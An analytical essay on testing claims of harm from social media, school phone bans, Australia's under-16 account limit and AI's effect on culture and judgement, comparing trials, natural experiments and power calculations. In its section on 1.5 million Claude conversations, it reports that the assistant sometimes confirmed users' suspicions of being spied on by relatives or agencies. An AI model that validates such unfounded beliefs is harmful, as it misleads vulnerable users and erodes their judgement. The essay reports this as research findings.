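Harm can also outlast its cause, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call hysteresis. Their Duolingo analogy and their reading of a recent experiment on X both rely on this idea. Turning on X's algorithm affected people who had been reading posts in date order, but turning it off had no detectable effect on people who were used to it. Perhaps the algorithm had already led the second group to accounts that they kept following. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may be different kinds of people.

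Hysteresis is an awkward argument for Haidt's side. If depression persists after teenagers quit social media, weak trial results are poor evidence that social media is harmless, but taking it away won't do much for teenagers who are already depressed. Haidt and Rausch also cite improvement after quitting as evidence of harm. They could say that the damage is partly reversible, but they would then need to say how much.

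Feedback loops make the length of a trial matter. Smokers who stop for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial might suggest that smoking is a safe way to control mood and weight. On YouTube, recommendations change what a viewer likes, and the algorithm then adjusts to the new tastes. A test at one moment can't show how the viewer and the algorithm have already influenced each other.

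Spillovers can also shrink the difference between the two groups in a trial by leaving both partly exposed. In one experiment, Meta switched some users to a feed in date order, but their friends kept sharing posts that they had found through the algorithm. Similarly, a girl who quits TikTok may still hear about its diets and feuds at lunch.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that near-zero results may often come from these problems and that trials will generally underestimate the effects of social media, though they accept that overestimates are also possible.

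### Paying for everyone to quit

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the difference between quitting a social media platform alone and quitting it with others. In the summer of 2023, they asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

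The method gave students a reason to answer honestly when stating the lowest payment they would accept to quit. A computer generated a payment, and a student whose minimum was below it could be selected to quit and receive the full amount. Overstating the minimum would not raise the payment, but students who did so might miss one they would have gladly accepted.

The researchers then asked how much money each student would want for quitting if every other participant at their university had also received an offer to quit. Finally, students chose whether all participants at their university, including themselves, should leave the platform. They could ask to be paid for this or give up money to make it happen.

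| Situation | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Quitting after an offer to all other participants | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| All participants quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Together, the first and last rows measure the cost of being left out in dollars. A TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 for everyone to quit, so being the only one without TikTok was $79 worse than being on a campus without it. For Instagram, the difference is $53. Among students who used a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common response was that they feared missing out.

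Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use something they would prefer nobody had. When they repeated the experiment with map apps, users still wanted money in return for everyone giving them up, so a general dislike of technology or a quirk of the method probably doesn't explain the results. Non-users may lose out too. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average payment to remove TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when students who don't use it are included.

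Measured in dollars, the evidence of a trap is weaker for Instagram. While 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit, only 46% of Instagram users would, and the median Instagram user would want to be paid $10 to accept it. But when the researchers asked students whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33% of TikTok users. The platforms rank in opposite order on the two questions, so the dollar amounts are a rough guide at best.

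The students were also self-selected, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. No campus ever switched off either platform, because the plan required recruiting two thirds of a university's students. Instagram and map users put the chance of this at about 45%, so many of them were putting a price on something they didn't expect to happen. Those who thought it more likely were at least as willing to pay, which partly eases this concern.

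The middle row of the table shows that the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave, even after an offer to everyone else. A simple agreement among friends to quit may therefore not last, because each of them might be tempted to go back.

None of these amounts measures mental health. A student who isn't depressed may want TikTok gone because it wastes her evenings, or a student may be wrong about how she would feel without it. The study provides better evidence against the common defence that people wouldn't use social media if it made them worse off than it does about mental health. It also makes it plausible that trials of individuals miss some of the benefit of quitting because quitting alone has its own disadvantages, but the researchers didn't measure mood, so they can't show this.

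### When the bowling league closes

Putnam's argument about television involves a similar trap. A bowling league with 40 members might need at least 32 to keep going. If ten of them stay home to watch television, the league closes, and the other 30 lose it too, including those who don't own a television.

A survey the following year would find that heavy viewers and people without a set were equally unlikely to bowl in a league. The correlation between television and membership would be zero, even though television had closed the league. Putnam estimated television's share of civic decline by comparing people who watched more with people who watched less, so his method would miss this loss. His estimate could therefore be too low, but reverse causation could also make it too high, and his data can't show which error is larger.

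Group effects amplify the effect of whatever made the first members leave, including evening jobs or a move to a distant suburb, so they don't make television a more likely explanation than the other causes Putnam considered. They can also make the loss hard to reverse. If a man gets rid of his television after his league has closed, he can't rejoin it, and starting a new one requires 32 people to join at once.

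Comparing cities that got television early and late could test this too. If clubs closed because members stayed home to watch television, people without a set should have lost memberships sooner in the cities that got it early. Olken's comparison of Indonesian villages probably includes some of these losses, because reception varied between whole villages, but it doesn't separate them from the direct effect of watching.

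### Can group effects excuse any result?

The group effects that a trial misses could be harmful or beneficial. Someone who believes that social media is harmful therefore can't assume that hidden group harm explains every trial that finds no benefit from quitting.

A boy who quits Snapchat alone can still ask a friend when the football match is. If his whole year group quits, perhaps nobody organises the match. A trial in which he quits alone would then overestimate the benefit of everyone quitting. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a real example of an overestimate. Trials suggested that measures such as user-written fact-checks on misleading posts work, but on a real platform the fact-checks often arrived too late to reduce engagement much.

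A British government pilot in May 2026 restricted social media for teenagers in 309 households. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports that participants' sleep, focus and wellbeing improved, but that many felt disconnected from friends. It is hard to predict whether restricting all teenagers would reduce that disconnection. A wider restriction should help if participants felt disconnected because their friends were still online, but it could make things worse if they had lost their main way of talking to friends.

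An age limit of 16 wouldn't remove a whole group from social media, because classmates turn 16 at different times and some would be the last in their class without an account. Born in Bradford's *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s* (2026) describes focus groups with 28 teenagers in which participants worried that classmates would get access months apart. One of the youngest in a year group expected to "fit in again" only after getting access back.

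People who claim there are group effects can make their claim testable by saying where those effects should appear. For example, teenagers who don't use social media should be worse off in schools where most pupils use it than in similar schools where few do. The benefit of quitting should grow with the share of a person's friends who quit. Studies of whole communities should find larger effects than trials of individuals.

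So far, there is little sign of a hidden group effect many times larger than the individual one. Braghieri and colleagues' estimate of the harm from Facebook's arrival at a whole college (0.085 SD) is only a little larger than Allcott and colleagues' estimate of the benefit to adults who stopped using it (0.060 SD). The comparison is rough, because the platform, the people and the questions all differed, and quitting may not undo all the harm of joining. The University of Birmingham's *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* also found no difference in anxiety or depression between schools that ban phones and schools that allow them at break, though pupils can still use their phones at home.

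### Restricting a whole year group

Researchers have begun to test restrictions on whole groups of teenagers. Behavioural Insights Team's *NOMO Social Media* (2025) describes a trial of an app that rewards pupils for cutting down together. The researchers randomly chose which British schools would introduce it between November 2025 and February 2026, and expected at least 14,000 pupils aged about 13 to 15 to take part. The main outcome is pupils' self-reported time on social media. Life satisfaction is only an exploratory outcome, measured with a single question. The trial can therefore show whether the app reduces social media use, but not much about depression. Bursztyn founded and runs the company that makes the app, so he has a financial interest in the idea of a collective trap.

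The IRL ("in real life") Trial in Bradford, England, tests effects on mental health more directly. Orben, who co-wrote the article with Bak-Coleman, leads it with the public health researcher Dan Lewer. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), describes a cluster randomised trial of 30 to 36 year groups in 10 to 12 schools, with a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. The trial randomly assigns year groups within each school to face restrictions or not, with at least one of each in every school.

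All pupils install an app on their phones. The app limits social media to one hour a day and blocks it from 9pm to 7am for six weeks in the restricted year groups, and only records use in the others. The main outcome is anxiety, which pupils report on a standard questionnaire before and after the six weeks. Depression and wellbeing are secondary outcomes.

The limit has apparently changed since the team registered the trial. Born in Bradford's *For researchers*, a page from the programme running the trial, gives a limit of two hours a day. According to the same page, pupils can override both the limit and the curfew, but they earn tickets for a prize draw if they don't. Bradford teenagers as young as 13 average about three hours a day, according to University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, so a typical pupil would lose about one hour under the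 new limit, compared with two under the old one. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp are exempt, so friends can still keep in touch.

In July 2026, ISRCTN listed the trial as not yet recruiting, with enrolment due to open on 7 September and a completion date of 31 May 2027. Born in Bradford expected to finish collecting data before Christmas 2026, and the results are due in spring or summer 2027.

With 12 schools, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.15 SD, close to the average benefit of 0.17 SD that Burnell and colleagues found in trials of individuals. If quitting together helps much more than quitting alone, the trial should find a clear benefit. It would probably miss a benefit as small as 0.060 SD, so a null result could rule out a large short-term effect on anxiety but not a small one.

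Restricting whole year groups still leaves some of the problems found in trials of individuals. Pupils know whether they face limits, so expectations could affect their answers. Some will have friends or siblings in unrestricted year groups. Six weeks is also too short to test whether years of use during puberty do lasting damage.

The trial also can't show how much of any benefit comes from cutting down together, because no pupils face the limits alone. Comparing it with earlier trials wouldn't settle this, since most of their participants were adults and many gave up only one platform. A better design would restrict everyone in some year groups, half the pupils in others and nobody in the rest. If restricted pupils did better in the fully restricted year groups than in the half-restricted ones, that would be direct evidence of a group effect. Such a trial may be hard to run in Britain after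 spring 2027, when the ban for under-16s is due to take effect.

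## School phone bans and Australia's age limit as tests

Governments and schools have begun restricting phone and social media use for whole groups of children without waiting for the results of trials such as the one in Bradford. These policies can test whether that use is harmful, but only if they reduce it. Haidt and Rausch predict that adolescent mental health will improve substantially if teenagers in general use social media much less. Lind, Schueller and Odgers think bans are unlikely to change young people's use for the better. They could both be right, because a ban that fails to reduce use would confirm the doubts about the policy without showing whether less use would have helped.

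A ten-year study of almost 1,200 Melbourne students offers a more exact prediction, specific enough to be proved wrong. AusSMC's *How social media was impacting the mental health of young Aussies* reports that the study's lead author, Nandi Vijayakumar, would expect about six fewer cases of depression or poor wellbeing for every 100 adolescents who cut their social media use from more than two hours a day to less than one. In 1News' *How does social media affect children's mental well-being* (2026), the researchers add that Australia's age limit should help younger adolescents most. The figure of six assumes that social media causes the whole link between heavy use and depression, so it may well be too high.

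School phone bans test only the effect of removing phones for the six or seven hours of the school day. Pupils still have their phones in the evening, when teenagers stay up using them. If a school ban did not improve pupils' mood, social media could still be harming them at home.

### Locking phones in pouches

The best American evidence on school bans comes from a team that includes two of the economists behind the large Facebook and Instagram trials. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studies schools that bought lockable pouches from the company Yondr. Pupils seal their phones in the pouches on arrival, carry the pouches all day and unlock them when they leave. Nearly 5,000 schools were using the pouches by 2026.

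The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing schools that adopted pouches with similar schools that never did. The two groups had followed similar trends before the pouches were introduced, and the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance. Most of the comparison schools also had phone rules, so the study measures the effect of pouches compared with ordinary, looser rules.

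The pouches clearly reduced phone use. Location signals from phones on school grounds had fallen about 30% by the third year. This drop understates the change among pupils, because the signals also come from teachers' phones and from phones that are switched on but idle. Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%, though they may have missed some pupils who got better at hiding it.

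In the year a school adopted phone pouches, pupils' wellbeing fell by about 0.2 standard deviations. By the second year after adoption, it was about 0.16 standard deviations higher than it would have been without the pouches. Researchers who stopped after a year would have concluded that phone bans make pupils unhappy.

Haidt and Rausch's idea of withdrawal doesn't explain the early fall very well, because they expect withdrawal to pass in a week or so. Conflict over the new rules is a better candidate, since suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year and the increase then faded.

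The later rise in wellbeing supports Haidt's argument, but it is less certain than the fall in phone use. Only schools that adopted pouches early have used them long enough to show a second-year effect. If those schools had unusually committed head teachers, their pupils might have done better than pupils at later adopters will. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of time from differences between early and late adopters. They also found no measurable improvement in online bullying or in how well pupils said they paid attention, so it isn't clear why wellbeing rose. Pupils may have talked to one another more at lunch, which is the benefit Haidt would emphasise, but the study didn't measure that.

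Average test scores hardly changed, and the study can rule out an improvement of more than about 0.008 SD. Scores rose by about 0.024 SD in high schools, particularly in maths, and fell by roughly half as much in middle schools. This counts against the idea that phones in class were greatly harming pupils' learning, although pupils with laptops could still find other distractions.

### Why Florida and Norway look different

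Other studies of school bans have found clearer benefits. Allcott and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Figlio and Ozek of a large urban school district in Florida that required pupils to keep their phones silent and out of sight all day. Disciplinary incidents rose at first, as they did with pouches. In the second year, attendance improved and test scores rose by about 0.6 percentile points overall and 0.9 in middle and high schools.

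The results of the two American studies are closer than they appear. The gain in high schools with pouches was also about 0.9 percentile points, and by the same conversion Florida's overall gain is only about 0.016 SD. The pouch study averages over three years, including the disruptive first year, whereas the Florida gains appeared in the second year.

The two studies do disagree about middle schools. Allcott and colleagues suggest that younger pupils may have found other ways to disrupt lessons, and phone activity fell less in middle schools than in high schools. The Florida study also made a different comparison. Every school in the district had the ban, so Figlio and Ozek compared schools where pupils had used phones a lot with schools where they had used them less. Their estimate would be too high if the schools with heavy phone use were improving for another reason, such as a faster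 recovery from the pandemic, and too low if the ban also helped the schools with little phone use.

The Norwegian results fit Haidt's account best. In a 2026 study, Abrahamsson found that phone bans in middle schools improved girls' grades and reduced mental health consultations and bullying.

The results may differ from those of the pouch study partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. Grades can reflect effort and behaviour that a standardised test misses. Consultation figures include only pupils who seek help, so a ban that greatly helped a few distressed girls could noticeably reduce consultations while hardly changing a school's average wellbeing. Fewer consultations could also mean that girls who needed help were not asking for it, but the fall in bullying makes that less likely. Medical records for girls at the American schools would show whether pouches have a similar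 effect.

### Australia's first year

Australia's age limit covers evenings and weekends too, so it should be a much stronger test. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and the law doesn't stop children from watching videos without an account.

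Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. One child can have several accounts and open new ones, so this figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using the platforms.

The online safety regulator, eSafety, is evaluating the law with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Just before the law took effect, eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers 803 of these children, all still under 16, gave in that survey with their answers in March and April 2026.

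The share with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Account ownership fell most on YouTube, which people can watch without an account.

Of the children who still had an account, 50.2% said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age. eSafety has an interest in this finding, because it enforces the law and would rather blame the companies than the policy. But the figure comes from the children's own answers, and outside academics reviewed the report. eSafety also complains, in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

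Three other surveys found widespread social media use among under-16s. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed about 400 adolescents from just before the law to three months after it. In a survey of 507 teenagers described in BFI's *Why Bans Fail* (2026), Bursztyn and others counted only about 27% of 14–15-year-olds as complying. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reported the most recent survey, a small study in JAMA Pediatrics, in December.

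| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety | Same children, aged 10–15, before and after | Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks: 85.9% to 81.5% |
| Barnes and colleagues | Same adolescents, before and after | Daily social media use: 78% to 69% at ages 14–15, 80% to 89% at 16 and over |
| BFI | Different ages, after the law | Used a restricted platform in the past week: 63.8% at ages 14–15, 87.1% at 16–18 |
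| Xinhua | 136 teenagers aged 14–15 in July 2026 and an earlier group in February 2024 | Daily use about the same |

The second row suggests a larger effect than the others. Daily use fell among 14–15-year-olds but rose in the older group, which the law didn't cover, and subtracting one change from the other gives a reduction of about 17 percentage points before rounding. Children normally use social media more as they get older, so a before-and-after comparison alone could hide part of the law's effect. But the older group had only 100 members, and under-16s had a new reason to understate their use.

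Barnes and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just below an age limit with people just above it. A teenager a few months short of 16 should be much like one who has just turned 16, except that the law applies only to the younger one. They estimated that the law reduced daily use by 5 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from a reduction of 92 points to an increase of 83. Only 87 teenagers were close enough to the limit to be included. The main result, that the law had no clear effect on use, is therefore almost no evidence about whether the law changed use.

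### Any change in wellbeing?

eSafety reports that children's sleep, self-esteem, wellbeing and distress all stayed much the same. Its figures are a little less tidy than that. The average score on a scale of psychological distress fell from 11.4 to 10.0, which would be an improvement, while the average wellbeing score slipped from 18.4 to 18.0, which would be a slight decline. Neither change says much about the law, because the first survey took place at the end of the Australian school year and the second a few months into the next one. Exams alone could affect how distressed a 15-year-old feels.

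When eSafety asked the children, 65.4% said the law had made no difference to them, 19.9% said its effect was negative and 11.5% said it was positive. Before the law took effect, 43.8% had expected a negative effect. Some had switched to other ways of keeping in touch. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* notes that the share using messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Michael West Media's *'A bit messy': jury still out on child social media ban* (2026) reports little sign of a fall in cyberbullying or image-based abuse after six months.

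Attitudes changed more than behaviour did. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought that children without it were missing out. This matters if teenagers stay on the platforms mainly because their friends do. But teenagers surveyed by Bursztyn and his co-authors said, on average, that they would comply only if about three quarters of their peers did. The researchers therefore expect compliance to fall unless enforcement changes.

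The computer scientist Alan Woodward told the Science Media Centre that the Australian studies all suggest "a simple ban is ineffective". AVPA, an association of companies that sell age checks, argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that platforms had barely begun checking ages, so the law hasn't had a proper test. The ban was ineffective as the platforms first applied it, as Woodward says, but AVPA, despite its commercial interest, is right that we can learn very little from these results about what would happen if children actually left the platforms.

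However, supporters could keep blaming weak compliance if children's mental health does not improve. MLex (2026) reported in August that eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, expected enforcement action against platforms and described the law's purpose as long-term cultural change. Supporters could make their claim testable by saying how far use has to fall, and by when, before they would expect children's mental health to improve.

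### How weak compliance hides an effect

Suppose a law persuades 20 in every 100 teenagers to stop using social media, and stopping improves their wellbeing by 0.2 SD. If the other 80 carry on as before, the average gain is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04 SD. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With a *d* of 0.04, each group needs about 9,800 people. If everyone had stopped, *d* would be 0.2 and each group would need about 390 people, one twenty-fifth as many.

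In eSafety's survey, use fell by only 4.4 percentage points. On the same assumptions, the average gain would be about 0.009 SD, and a study would need about 200,000 people in each group to detect it. Surveying the same children twice reduces that number, because researchers can allow for how each child felt at the start, but it would still be far larger than the few thousand in the evaluation. So we would expect no visible improvement in Australia even if leaving social media helps as much as the trials suggest.

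The calculation could be too pessimistic if the law also led other children to cut down on social media, or if those who stayed benefited from having fewer friends online. It could also be too optimistic, because the first children to leave may be those who hardly used social media and would have less to gain.

Comparing children who lost their accounts with children who kept them, as eSafety plans to do, brings back confounding. A girl who lost her account may have stricter parents, or may have given her real age when she signed up. A better comparison would use the platforms' delays in checking accounts. If they checked accounts in random order, researchers could compare children checked early with similar children still waiting.

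The British government's pilot had the opposite problem. Its restrictions affected most of the participants, but it had too few of them. ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* explains that 309 households each tried one of three restrictions for a month: a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or the removal of selected apps. Teenagers in all three groups reported better sleep and concentration, though some got round the rules by using other devices.

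The curfew improved sleep most consistently and was the easiest restriction for families to keep up. Removing the apps helped concentration most but also did the most damage to social life. However, participants knew which restriction they had and reported their own results. If the households were split equally, the pilot could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD between groups, which is twice the average benefit in trials of quitting.

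### A country with no control group

Better enforcement would make the ban's effect larger, but it wouldn't provide a comparison group, because every Australian under 16 came under the law on the same day. Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* mentions hopes that the ban could serve as a natural before-and-after experiment. But adolescent depression in the United States has fallen since 2021 without any such law, so if Australian teenagers improve by 2027, part of the improvement might have happened anyway.

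Teenagers just over 16 are a reasonable comparison group for studying social media use, but a poor one for studying mental health. Someone who turned 16 last month was under the same law until then, and any harm from earlier years would still be there. Older teenagers may also lose touch with younger friends who leave the platforms. And researchers can't use a comparison at 16 to measure the effect on 12-year-olds, whom Haidt and the Melbourne researchers both expect to benefit most.

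Researchers could eventually use the law to test the effect of joining social media, which they can't do with trials of quitting. Felton points out that the two effects are the same size only if earlier years of use don't change how a person responds. If platforms enforce the law, a child who was ten when it began could reach 16 without having had an account, but not until about 2031, long after eSafety's last planned survey in late 2027. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* includes plans to link the survey to health and education records, which researchers could keep collecting for these children.

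Other countries could supply the missing comparison by adopting limits at different times. Britain plans to start in 2027. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) lists France, Portugal, Austria and Denmark among countries that planned to act in 2026, though plans often slip. Researchers could then use the method used in the broadband and Facebook studies. If teenagers' mental health improved soon after each country's limit began, but not in countries still waiting, a worldwide recovery from the pandemic would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

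Differences between the laws would help too. France's proposed limit is 15 and Britain's is 16, so 15-year-olds could join social media in France but not in Britain, while 14-year-olds would be barred in both. If a gap between the countries appeared only among 15-year-olds, it would be hard to attribute to the economy or the school system.

Countries don't choose their dates at random, though. A government may act when teenage distress is at its worst, and then some improvement is likely to follow whatever it does. It may also ban phones in schools or pay for more counsellors in the same year. Surveying more teenagers wouldn't make up for the small number of countries, because a recession or a change of government affects everyone in a country at once.

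The comparison also needs surveys with the same questions in every country, starting before the limits take effect. Australia's official baseline started only in November 2025, a month before its law took effect. Countries still debating a limit have time to start earlier, but if most of them adopt one within a year or two, few countries without a limit will be left for comparison.

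## Testing claims that AI erodes culture and judgement

It may already be too late to survey young people before most of them start using AI. In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) cite an Ofcom survey in which four in five British 13–17-year-olds were using generative AI, such as chatbots. They note that AI has spread faster than social media did.

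### Losing influence and losing judgement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest claim. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and beliefs need people to pass them on. If AI takes over these roles, human influence could fade even if every AI system does what its users ask and none tries to seize power.

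Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas and customs that compete to spread. Customs that badly damaged the communities practising them tended to disappear along with those communities, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually also consume most stories and arguments, a harmful idea could keep spreading even without people to adopt it. In the milder version of this future, human culture thrives but matters less, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences but little influence in the states around them. In the extreme version, culture changes too fast for people to follow and no longer benefits them.

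The epistemic claim is that individuals who rely on AI lose the ability or the habit of judging for themselves. Either claim could be true without the other. If AI made most of a country's films and news, its people could lose their influence over culture even if they still thought carefully and independently. People could also stop checking what chatbots tell them while humans still wrote nearly everything else they read.

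People can lose a skill without losing judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. A decline in people's unaided arithmetic would therefore be weak evidence that AI erodes their judgement.

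### Which obstacles return

Claims about AI face nearly all the obstacles from the earlier disputes. People who don't use AI are becoming rarer, and they still read emails and articles that others wrote with it. People also choose how much to use it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, twice about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. A broken friendship could also both lower someone's wellbeing and lead them to use a chatbot.

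The product changes quickly too. J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology and society at Cornell, told the University of Cambridge that research on such products can be out of date before it is finished. The outcomes are also harder to agree on than depression, which researchers can at least measure with standard questionnaires. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many social systems have no outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

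Group-level effects such as spillovers and feedback loops can distort the results of trials of AI, just as they can with social media. If AI makes everyone's writing more alike, a reader who gives up AI for a month will still read articles that have become more alike.

Companies also hold most of the data. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that technology companies can distort the evidence without faking anything, by publishing only favourable results or choosing designs unlikely to detect harm. They criticise a collaboration in which Meta gives four research teams data about teenagers but doesn't let them request the posts those teenagers saw. Two of Mansfield's co-authors, Andrew Przybylski and Matti Vuorre, are contributing to that collaboration, so researchers disagree about whether restricted access is better than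 none.

### What is easier to study this time

Most social media research relied on teenagers' guesses about their screen time, whereas a chatbot's log contains the user's questions and the chatbot's answers. Researchers can sometimes get these logs without the company's permission, because many countries give people a right to copies of their own data, which they can donate to a study. But the logs don't record what users did after they closed the app.

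Researchers can also randomise particular features. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared a text chatbot with neutral and engaging voice versions, and personal conversations with other tasks. This is a good way to find out which design is safer, but it can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial of this kind, in which participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

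Social media companies could randomise features too, and sometimes did. A bigger difference is that Putnam and Haidt were explaining declines that had already happened, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are mostly warning about one that hasn't. So supporters of the warning can choose their measures and make predictions before they see the results. They would still face the age-period-cohort problem if, say, a national survey found that young adults had become worse at reasoning.

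A warning about the future is also harder to refute. If human influence collapses only after AI passes some threshold, we should expect little harm today. Kulveit and colleagues list where such thresholds lie as an open research question. Until someone proposes an answer, hardly any result from the next few years could count against their warning.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two pairs had reasons to hope for opposite results.

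To protect users' privacy, Claude itself rated the conversations for the risk that the user would come to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to the AI, or let the AI make a personal decision. In some conversations, Claude told users they were right to suspect that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

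Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

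Sharma and colleagues think these last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never say so. But errors in the ratings could also make the figures too high. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would produce about two thirds of the 0.076%.

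The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and found that risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise may partly reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Suppose 100 rated conversations include five risky ones and 50 complaints about mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 20, the risky share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the risky conversations are the same. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

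The study is good evidence that these conversations happen, but much weaker evidence that people's judgement is now worse than it would be without AI, because it has no comparison group. A man who asks Claude whether his neighbours are watching him might otherwise have asked an online forum that agreed with him, or a brother who told him to see a doctor.

### Fractions without help

Trials can supply the missing comparison, at least for short periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 participants in total. In the largest, people solved three easy fraction problems alone and then worked through 11 more, with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. Those with the assistant then lost access to it without warning, and everyone tried three final problems alone. Among the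 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. Those who had used the assistant also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its comparison was less fair. It excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, and people with the AI assistant could solve enough by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants probably stayed in the AI group.

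The larger experiment is fairly convincing evidence that copying answers is a poor way to practise. It doesn't show that AI took away an ability people already had, because the group without AI also got to practise on 11 problems. Nor does it show that the effect lasts beyond the 15-minute experiment.

The damage appeared mainly among the 61% who said they used the assistant to get answers directly. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and the 37 who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%. The group without AI had almost the same experience but solved only 77%, so the non-users were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Yet the groups hadn't differed significantly on the early problems, so comparing light and heavy users of AI can mislead even when researchers have tested everyone beforehand.

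Liu and colleagues also cite a trial in which AI help with maths practice worsened high school students' later unaided work, though a version designed to support learning did less harm. If this result holds up, how much society loses will depend a lot on which kind of assistant people get.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a trial much like those in which people left Facebook. They blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 625 ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or one day. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

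Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, not for company. Some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. By replacing these conversations, a useful tool could plausibly make people a little lonelier without anyone noticing. But as in the Facebook trials, participants knew what they had given up, and some may have expected to feel more sociable.

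Two weeks after the break ended, people who had taken the longer break were less lonely than the others by 0.16 SD. They also said they were still using AI less, although the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference in use. The lasting benefit might come from this lower use, or from keeping up the contacts they had made. But only 442 people answered this follow-up survey, and the lonelier ones might have stopped answering.

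The trial can't show what would happen if a whole country used less AI. When one person asks a colleague for help, the colleague also gets some company, a benefit the trial doesn't measure. But if everyone asked colleagues for help, those colleagues might run out of time or patience.

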